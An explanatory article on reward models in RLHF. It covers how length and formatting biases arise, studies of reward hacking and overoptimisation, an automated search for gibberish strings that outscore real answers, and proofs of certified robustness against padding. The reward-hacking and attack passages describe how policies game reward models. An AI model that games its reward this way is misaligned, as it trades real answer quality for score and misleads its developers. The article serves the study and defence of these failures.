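# Certified robustness of reward models against verbose and templated responses

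## What a reward model does and what it means to certify one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Developers use this score in place of human judgement when they train a language model, because asking a person about every response would cost too much. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

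A response may score higher than it deserves because it contains padding (text that lengthens it without improving it) or follows a template (a reusable form, such as a stock opening, a bulleted list or a closing summary, that fits any question). Researchers can test a reward model against such tricks, or they can try to certify it, which means proving that tricks of a certain kind and size will never work.

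### From preference pairs to a score

The training data usually consist of comparisons rather than grades. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took Reddit posts, gathered summaries of each from several models and from the post's own author, and paid labelers to pick the better of two. They released 64,832 such comparisons. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even careful readers disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Other teams ask for rankings. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert notes that scattering these heavily overlapping pairs through the dataset makes the reward model overfit, so teams usually keep all the pairs from one prompt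 in the same training batch.

To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ for the response the labeler chose and $y_r$ for the one the labeler rejected. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability of that choice at

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

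Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 in favour of the chosen response, and 2.13 at a margin of 2 in favour of the rejected one. A score has no meaning by itself because the formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to every score does not change the loss.

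The loss also contains no term for why a response won. If longer responses won more often in the training data, a network that gives credit for length will fit the data better than one that does not. A spurious feature is a property, such as length here, that correlates with preference in the training data but does not make a response better. Length can carry much of the signal. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced a learned reward model with a score based on length alone. On one question-answering dataset, the model trained with this score beat its starting point in 56% of simulated comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the learned reward model.

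The network itself is normally a language model with its last layer exchanged. The language model processes prompt and response together and produces an internal vector at each token (a word or piece of a word). The reward model keeps the vector at the final token, $h(x,y)$, and passes it through a linear head:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b.$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant that cancels in every margin. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this design, with a randomly initialised linear layer on the language model's final embedding. Alternatives such as prompting a language model to act as a judge and write a verdict tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks, according to Lambert. The linear head matters for certification because it is the only part of the network simple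 enough to analyse with exact algebra.

### A ranking that flips

Suppose a prompt asks whether the Moon makes its own light. One response is correct: "No. The Moon reflects light from the Sun." A second is equally short but wrong: "Yes. The Moon's surface gives off a faint glow." A third makes the same wrong claim in a longer, templated form. It opens with "Great question! Let's break this down," spreads the claim over four bullet points, and closes with a paragraph that begins "In summary".

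Suppose the feature vector had only three entries, for apparent correctness, length and template style, with weights of 2, 0.6 and 0.5 and $b = 0$. (Real feature vectors have thousands of entries, and none of them comes with a label.)

| Response | Correctness | Length | Template | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, two sentences | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.12 |
| Wrong, two sentences | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.92 |
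| Wrong, padded and templated | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.50 |

The correct answer scores 1.20 higher than the bare wrong answer, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 77% chance that a labeler would choose the correct one. It scores 0.38 lower than the dressed-up version of the wrong answer, which makes the same claim about the Moon, and the chance drops to 41%.

### Two ways to use the scores

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling, which changes no weights. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the two candidates are the correct answer and the padded one, best-of-2 returns the padded one.

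Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes some more likely and others less. Many current methods decide which is which by comparing each response with its siblings. For a group of $K$ responses to the same prompt, the advantage of response $j$ is its score minus the group's average:

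$$A_j = r(x,y_j) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x,y_k).$$

This is the form in Dr. GRPO, a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantage but not its sign. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for a small update and a single response considered in isolation, the change in the response's log-probability is roughly the advantage times a quantity that is never negative. A positive advantage therefore makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In a group made of the correct Moon answer and the padded one, the average is 2.31, so the correct answer has an advantage of −0.19 and training makes it *less* likely. The sign also depends on the other responses in the group.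 If the correct answer is grouped with the bare wrong one instead, its advantage is +0.60.

Left to itself, this process can carry the policy far from the kind of text on which the reward model learned. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. They keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{start}}$, and train on

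$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it discourages outputs too different from those the reward model saw in training. Best-of-N needs no such penalty because its divergence has a known approximate value, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which grows slowly: about 1.8 at N = 16 and about 8 at N = 8,192.

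### Measuring reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring it is expensive because true quality means human judgement, and plotting a curve with many points takes many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids this expense by using a second reward model in place of human judges.

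The design used by Gao and colleagues has become standard. Experimenters treat the scores of a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters in the original study, as true quality. The gold model labels pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. The experimenters then train smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Next, the experimenters optimise a policy against a proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and score its responses with both models to see how the gap between the scores changes as the optimisation gets stronger.

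The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and came down. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-N followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and under reinforcement learning $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and its data (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty strength above). By the first formula the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 and then checked it at 60,000, which makes it a real prediction and not only a curve drawn through known points.

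Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to the proxy failing outside its training data. If the proxy differed from the gold score only by well-behaved random noise, selecting on it would be less efficient, but a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score. They use length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training set, the proxy could learn to reward length and keep rewarding it past the point where it improves answers. They also report seeing policies produce very long answers where short ones would have been preferable.

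More data helps, but slowly. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, the proxies in that study barely beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data raised the score by less than the one before. A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy almost as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth. In their theory, the amount of data also limits how much optimisation is useful. Once the KL divergence passes roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the data provides no more information to guide further optimisation.

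Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would have, but did not raise the gold score achievable at a given divergence. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

The gold model is itself a reward model, and Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. This omission matters for length and templates because, if the gold score rises with padding, a proxy that has learned to reward padding will look accurate and the experiment will show no hacking.

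### Tests and proofs

Most evidence about robustness is empirical. A tester applies known attacks, such as adding filler sentences or recasting an answer as bullet points, to many responses and counts how often the ranking flips. A low count is evidence that the reward model resists those attacks, but little evidence that it resists new ones, which matters because training a policy against the model amounts to a long automated search for new attacks.

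Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated set, including changes nobody has thought of, can alter a stated decision. The proof often gives a certified radius, which is the size of change within which the decision stays the same. The idea comes from work on classifiers, where a common way to get a radius is randomized smoothing, which repeatedly adds random noise to an input and takes the classifier's most frequent answer.

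Every certificate has four parts, and leaving one out makes it easy to read too much into the rest.

- **The decision protected.** It may be which of two responses scores higher, or whether a response's advantage is positive. Protecting a ranking does not protect the scores themselves, which may move a good deal.
- **The quantity perturbed.** It could be the response's text, the feature vector $h$ or the reward model's own parameters.
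- **The distance used.** For text this might be the number of inserted words; for vectors it is commonly the $\ell_2$ distance, the ordinary straight-line one.
- **The confidence level.** Some proofs hold outright, given their assumptions. Where a method estimates something by random sampling, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability, say 99.9%.

The Moon example is small enough to certify by hand. The correct answer leads the bare wrong one by 1.20, and each unit of length adds 0.6 to the score, so adding less than 2 units of length to the wrong answer cannot flip the ranking. Here the decision is the ranking, the perturbed quantity is the length entry of the wrong answer's feature vector, the distance is the plain difference, and the result is certain. The certificate does not protect against the padded answer, which adds only 1.8 units of length but wins because its template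 adds another 0.5 to the score. The proof is still valid, because the set of changes it covers does not include adding a template.

With a real reward model, even the first half of that calculation is hard, because one added sentence can shift every entry of $h$ at once, by amounts nobody knows in advance. Ono and colleagues instead hold the responses fixed and ask how far the weights $w$ would have to move before the sign of a response's advantage flips. Their radius concerns errors in the reward model, so a large one does not guarantee that the same response would keep its rank if someone padded a rival.

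A radius of either kind also doesn't show that the protected decision was right. The padded Moon answer scores 0.38 higher than the correct one, so an editor could cut its length by up to 0.63 units and it would provably still score higher.

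## How reward models come to favour length and templates

The Moon example assumed that the reward model gives credit for length and template style. A real reward model learns to do this from its training data, and so ultimately from whoever labelled the pairs. The labels usually favour long or formatted responses only slightly, but the learned score can favour them much more strongly. A policy trained on that score then produces more of whatever it rewards.

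### The lean in the labels

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting in the preferred and rejected responses of several public datasets. Three of them show the range:

| Dataset and labeler | Response | Mean words | With bold text | With a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human users | Preferred | 192 | 7.6% | 38.8% |
| | Rejected | 160 | 4.5% | 31.7% |
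| AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | Preferred | 325 | 42.8% | 61.7% |
| | Rejected | 239 | 16.8% | 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 with four criteria | Preferred | 198 | 3.2% | 34.5% |
| | Rejected | 175 | 2.6% | 27.9% |

GPT-4, the OpenAI model that labelled two of these datasets, favours longer responses and bold text more than people do when it gives a single overall verdict. For UltraFeedback, it graded helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and the preferred and rejected responses differ less in length and bold text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that grading separately reduces the influence of format on the result.

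The counts do not prove that formatting caused voters to prefer a response, because stronger models may write better answers and also use more bold text. Some added length is also useful.

Guessing that the longer response won predicts preference labels only a little better than chance. Singhal and colleagues found this guess correct for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, a question-answering dataset with human labels, 59.6% of pairs of Stack Exchange answers, where upvotes decide the winner, and 63.1% of pairs in RLCD, a dialogue dataset with synthetic labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference collection, which many open reward models use as training data. When only one response had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

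### How a lean becomes a rule

The Bradley–Terry loss turns that 65.5% into a fixed bonus. Suppose list formatting were the only feature the reward model could use. The loss is lowest when the bonus $w$ for a list satisfies $\sigma(w) = 0.655$, which gives

$$w = \log\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64.$$

A bonus of 0.64 for lists describes the annotators accurately, since it reproduces their 65.5% preference for responses with lists. But best-of-N sampling picks the response with the highest score, so when two responses are otherwise equal, the one with a list always wins. It also beats any response without a list whose other features add less than 0.64 more to the score. A real reward model fits thousands of features together, so the actual bonus will differ, but picking the highest score still turns a preference that annotators usually show into one that is always applied when other features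 are equal.

In an early study, *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue data, scored 4,000 responses with it, and found that scores rose strongly with length. They treat length as a confounder because it correlates with a response's content and annotators tend to favour it. They add that a network that relies on length may look nearly perfect on held-out data. Held-out pairs normally come from the same annotators and have the same bias towards length, so the shortcut works there too.

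Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt and correlated length with reward model score within each group. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. In WebGPT's preference data, the longer response had been preferred barely more than half the time.

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" tracked the reward margin of every training pair across passes over the data to see how a slight preference for longer responses could produce a strong correlation between length and reward. Most margins stayed near zero, which means the reward model learned little from most pairs. The large positive margins belonged mainly to pairs in which the longer response had won, and when the model was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer response. A fairly small set of easy pairs that favour length may therefore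 shape the whole model. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but only reduced it from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD.

These findings are observational, but Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that shows cause. They deleted every pair containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added back a small number of pairs in which both responses had the same text but only the preferred one had the format. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs per format, again differing only in format. A model with no format bias should score the formatted version higher about half the time.

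| Share of biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The base dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is about 500 pairs and 0.14% is about 100. The winner and loser in each added pair differ only in format, which makes the format preference unusually easy to learn. The same number of natural pairs, in which many things differ at once, would probably have less effect. Still, the experiment shows that very little data can create a format bias, and that a developer who merges several datasets could import one from a very small dataset.

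### Changing one feature at a time

The same kind of test works on reward models already in use. FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model in the study by Zhang and colleagues, scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs and the list version higher in 68.5%. ArmoRM favoured bold in 98% of pairs but was indifferent to lists (50.5%). OffsetBias, which was derived from FsfairX by further training against several other biases, favoured bold less often than FsfairX (77.5%) but lists more often (84%). Evidently, a reward model's preference for one template feature does not reliably predict its preference for another.

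The two versions are otherwise the same, so even a tiny bonus for bold text lets the bold version win every comparison. A rate of 98% therefore shows that the bonus is consistent, but the bonus could be small. It could also be justified, because readers may like bold text too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues address the second point by asking people to judge the same pairs. They studied five features: length, structure (mostly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, then rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature. It then rewrote that version to weaken the feature again, and the two rewrites formed the pair. Because both were rewrites, traces of rewriting should not decide the comparison. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because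 these needed subject knowledge.

They tested four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork data, and three commercial language models acting as judges. They measured skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with the stronger feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority.

Across all features, the models preferred the version with the feature strengthened in more than 60% of pairs, and they disagreed with the paid human annotators in 39.4%. Models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, the most lopsided preference in the study. Yet structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five features for reward models, around 15%, because the annotators chose the structured version about as often. The reward models diverged more from the annotators on length, preferring the longer version in 60.1%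 of pairs, while the annotators preferred it in only 33.7%.

The study also measures how the difference in a feature between two responses correlates with which response was preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for those of a strong reward model. People slightly disfavoured the strengthened feature while the reward model clearly favoured it, and this difference in direction matters more than the sizes of the correlations. In the Skywork training data, structure and jargon had correlated positively with human choices, and Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify small regularities of this kind. The evidence is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it, because they did not retrain a reward model on data without those regularities.

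The researchers then tried to train these preferences away. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, which was still labelled as rejected. They trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, adding some ordinary examples for structure and jargon. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model skew and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

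The changes for each feature, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, are less even:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
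| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Nearly all of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness. The repaired models chose longer responses less often, but their agreement with people on length did not measurably improve, and their agreement on structure may have fallen. Training a model to reject lists makes little sense where people want them. The intervals are wide because each feature had 100 pairs, and human judgments were less consistent on length than on the other four features. All the questions were single-turn and in English.

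### From the score to the policy

When the score includes a bonus for length, writing longer answers is one of the easiest ways for a policy to raise it. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the average WebGPT answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only answers of similar length, grouped into bands 20 tokens wide, 2% of the gain in score remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where answers were already near the length limit before training.

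The experiment with a score based only on length supports the same conclusion. The score rose as an answer approached a target length and fell beyond it. The policy trained on it beat the model it started from in 59% of comparisons on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD, against 58% and 63% for the policy trained with a learned reward model. The length score therefore reproduced most of the gains from RLHF, at least as rated by the judges, which were language models and may have favoured length.

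Longer answers don't fully explain the result, though. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, although those responses were longer than those from the policy trained on the length score. Without the KL penalty, that policy's win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents repetitive filler, so the policy lengthens its responses with more descriptive writing instead.

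Formatting spreads in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues used their deliberately biased reward models to train policies with direct preference optimization (DPO). In their setup, the policy writes five responses to each prompt and trains on the pair that the reward model scores highest and lowest. The starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, already used bold text and lists heavily. Training increased both with every reward model, including the one whose data had contained neither format. Adding biased pairs to a reward model's data further increased the policy's use of the format those pairs favoured.

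The effect was stronger when the policy kept learning from fresh responses. In a second set of runs, after the first of three rounds, a policy trained on 20,000 pairs was already about as biased as one trained on 60,000 pairs in a single batch. Later rounds increased the bias, and PPO also produced more formatting than single-batch training. In each round, the current reward model scores new responses and the policy learns to produce more of what scores well, and changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content.

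In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) show the pattern with newer policies. They used GRPO to train two small language models against RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model from 2024. Answers from Qwen3-4B grew from 274 to 331 words. Their average quality score, with Claude Sonnet 5 as judge, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10, while the judge's measure of unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74. Answers from Llama-3.2-3B grew less, from 301 to 318 words, and their quality score rose from 3.85 to 4.02.

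### Length and style in recent reward models

Reward-model developers have known about length bias for years, and some now curate their data to reduce it. The newest measurements suggest that this has worked, and in some cases has overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, with three answers to each: a correct one, an incorrect one of similar length, and the correct one lengthened from about 170 words to nearly 480. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long.

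An older reward model built on DeBERTa showed the familiar bias towards length. It could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones when both were short, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and ranked the short incorrect answer above the long correct one more often than they should. Penalising padding is reasonable, but not when the penalty outweighs correctness. With such a model, a policy could increase its reward by cutting answers short.

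Length also correlates less with score than it once did. On AlpacaEval prompts with 64 candidate responses each, the absolute correlation between length and score within a prompt averaged 0.10 across the five models, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in a 2023 study. The drop is large, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and candidate responses.

Style has not improved in the same way. Liu and colleagues built a test set from human votes in which style conflicts with the response people preferred. Five unmodified reward models averaged 32.8% preference accuracy on it, well below the 50% expected by chance. The most recent of them, a small model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, scored 22.9%. Fein and colleagues tested other models from that family, whose training data they describe as curated against verbosity. Correcting for length, then, does not automatically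 correct for style. However, "style" in such a test can include length, so some researchers now count each feature separately. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers.

Some stylistic preferences have no obvious marker to count. To measure how much a response reads like a given language model's own writing, Fein and colleagues compared the probability that model assigned to the response with the probabilities assigned by nine others. They did this for ten language models, and scores from all five reward models correlated with the measure. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, and the newest reward models were no better than the old one. Part of the correlation could reflect quality, if some of those language models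 write better answers.

The reward models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so these 2026 measurements do not cover the newest releases.

### High scores without meaning

Reward models can favour gibberish as well as length and lists. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to look for high-scoring text outside ordinary language. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The search found strings of disconnected fragments that contained no coherent answer but scored 43.78 on average, compared with 17.48 for reference answers written by GPT-5. All 800 strings tested scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. A related reward model built on Qwen scored the gibberish higher in 93% of cases.

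Neither strangeness nor length alone explains these scores. Random strings of 2,048 tokens averaged −3.42 on the Llama-based model, and none beat a reference answer. In a second version of the attack, responses cut off at 1,792 tokens still scored below the GPT-5 average, while the full 2,048-token responses scored above 30. The search ran without the usual KL penalty, so standard training is much less likely to produce such responses. But a model that ranks ordinary answers well still gives them high scores, and counting words or bullet points would not reveal this.

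## How a certified radius is computed, and what it could say about padded text

Randomized smoothing is the leading way to compute a certified radius for networks as large as a reward model. Exact methods determine whether any harmful change exists within a given distance, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, knew of none that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so the proof still holds for larger networks, though they take more computation.

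### Adding noise and taking a vote

The procedure works for any classifier whose input is a list of numbers.

1. Make many copies of the input and add Gaussian noise to each, which means adding a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every number.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and take the most common answer. This vote is the "smoothed" classifier.
3. From the counts, compute a lower bound $p$ on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer.
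4. If $p$ exceeds one half, certify the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here σ is the noise level, not the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point with a fraction $p$ of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. For $p = 0.9$ that point is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64. Moving the input a straight-line distance of less than 0.64 cannot change the vote.

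The proof considers the worst classifier that would still give the winning answer with probability $p$ on noisy copies of the original input. Suppose an attacker shifts the input by a distance $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst classifier is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, so that the attacker moves straight towards it. The winning answer then keeps a probability of

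$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half exactly when $\delta < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the vote and a shift of 0.64 leaves 50%. Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone, because the flat-boundary classifier really does change its answer just beyond this one.

The true probability can't be computed exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and a fresh 100,000 to estimate its probability. They then take a one-sided binomial confidence bound, which is the lowest probability still plausible given the count. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, which lowers the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56.

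Sampling also limits the radius when every copy agrees. With $n$ unanimous copies and an allowed failure rate α, the bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, which approaches 1 slowly. For α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the certified radius than the one before. For a reward model, every noisy copy requires another pass through a network with billions of parameters. More noise would also raise the radius but reduce accuracy.

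### From a class label to a reward margin

The same procedure applies to reward models because the sign of a reward margin is a yes-or-no answer to whether the first of two responses to a prompt scores higher. Before the first layer, the network turns each token of a response into a vector, called its embedding. The procedure repeatedly adds noise to the second response's embeddings and records the sign of the margin. If the first response wins with probability at least 0.9 under noise with σ = 0.5, it still wins more than half the time under the same noise after any change to the second response's embeddings of length less than 0.64.

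This guarantee covers only the vote, so it does not apply if a developer certifies the vote and then trains on ordinary single-pass scores. Pairwise votes also do not always produce a consistent ranking, because with noise on every response, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, each by a majority.

Smoothing the score avoids such cycles. Cohen and colleagues point to a later generalisation: if a function takes values between 0 and 1 and $s$ is its average under the noise, then moving the input changes $\Phi^{-1}(s)$ by at most the distance moved divided by σ. A developer could map the reward into that range and average it under the noise. Suppose two responses have averages of 0.8 and 0.6. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ gives 0.84 and 0.25, so with σ = 0.5 the lower-scoring response would have to move by at least 0.29 for its average to reach 0.8.

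At the last layer, no sampling is necessary. The reward model's head is linear, and for a linear classifier the distance to the boundary has an exact formula, which smoothing only reproduces. If one response's feature vector changes, the smallest change that flips the ranking has length

$$\frac{|\text{reward margin}|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

In the Moon example, the weights are 2, 0.6 and 0.5, so $\lVert w \rVert$ is 2.15, and dividing the margin of 1.20 by this norm gives a radius of 0.56. Padding and templating the wrong answer moved its features by 1.8 units of length and 1 unit of template style. That is a distance of 2.06, which is far outside the radius.

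That calculation used the padded answer's features, which the example gives. For a real network, it would need a proven bound on how far added text can move the features, and Cohen and colleagues describe existing bounds of this type as very loose for expressive networks.

### Why a ball around the embeddings misses added words

A response of 300 tokens, with embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, is a point in a space of about 1.2 million dimensions. Adding 100 words produces a point in a larger space. The ball around the original response contains only texts of the original length, so it excludes the padded response at any radius.

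Reserving blank positions at the end of every response does not help much. Suppose the embedding of a blank lies at distance 1 from that of a typical word. Filling 100 blanks then moves the input by $\sqrt{100} = 10$, but the largest certifiable radius in the table above is 1.91. To reach 10 with 100,000 samples, σ would have to be about 2.6. At that noise level, even an ideal observer choosing between two words whose embeddings are a distance 1 apart would be right only about 58% of the time. Words inserted at the start are harder still to certify against, because they also shift every later word to a new position.

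Work on text classifiers has run into the same problem. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that certificates based on noise in embedding space typically cover no edits to the text. One such method, Text-CRS, is claimed to handle inserted words, but its guarantee, restated as a number of edits, is zero for any text longer than two words, according to calculations in *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024).

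### Replacing, masking and deleting words

Other methods apply the randomness to the words themselves. Some early certificates allow an attacker to replace words only with synonyms. A broader kind covers any replacement by masking, which hides each token behind a blank marker with probability β and takes a vote over many masked copies. If an attacker replaces $m$ tokens, then with probability $\beta^m$ the masks hide all of them and the altered text looks the same as the original. In the remaining draws the attacker might win everything, so an answer with probability $p$ keeps at least

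$$p - (1 - \beta^m).$$

With $p = 0.95$ and β = 0.9, this stays above one half for up to five replaced tokens.

Masking keeps the length of the text visible, so it is useless against padding. An added word leaves an extra position in every masked copy, which means no masked copy of the padded text matches one of the original. Huang and colleagues point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word voids every certificate based on substitution.

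Deleting a word also removes its position. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, used deletion to build a certificate for malware detection, where attackers insert bytes into files. Their method deletes each element of a sequence independently with a fixed probability, runs the classifier on what remains, and takes a vote over repeated runs. The certificate covers insertions and substitutions as well as deletions, even though the noise only deletes. The proof relies only on the fact that two similar sequences often become identical after deletions.

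### How much padding the deletion method can certify

Padding is the simplest case. Suppose we delete each token in both responses of a pair with probability $d$, and let $\mu$ be the probability that the first response then wins. Now suppose an attacker adds $k$ tokens to the second response.

In a share $d^k$ of the draws, all $k$ added tokens disappear. Each deletion is independent of the others, so what remains in those draws follows the same distribution as if the padding had never existed, and the first response wins with probability $\mu$. Assume the worst for all other draws, namely that the padded response always wins. The first response still wins with probability at least

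$$d^k \mu,$$

and it keeps the majority as long as this exceeds one half, which means

$$k < \frac{\log(2\mu)}{\log(1/d)}.$$

For $\mu = 0.95$, the limit is 6 added tokens at $d = 0.9$ and 63 at $d = 0.99$. The proof holds wherever the tokens are added and whatever they contain, so it covers both stock openings and optimised gibberish. No better bound is possible without further knowledge of the reward model. For example, a reward model could favour any response containing even one token of a particular filler. If none of the filler's words appeared in the original, the first response would then win with probability exactly $d^k\mu$.

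The published theorem agrees. For an original $y$ and an altered text $\bar y$, Huang and colleagues prove in *RS-Del* that the probability of the original answer is at least

$$d^{\,|\bar y|-|y|}\left(\mu - 1 + d^{\,\frac{1}{2}(D + |y| - |\bar y|)}\right),$$

where the bars denote length and $D$ is the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turns one text into the other. With $k$ added tokens, the length difference and $D$ both equal $k$. The second exponent is therefore zero, the bracket reduces to $\mu$, and the bound is $d^k\mu$.

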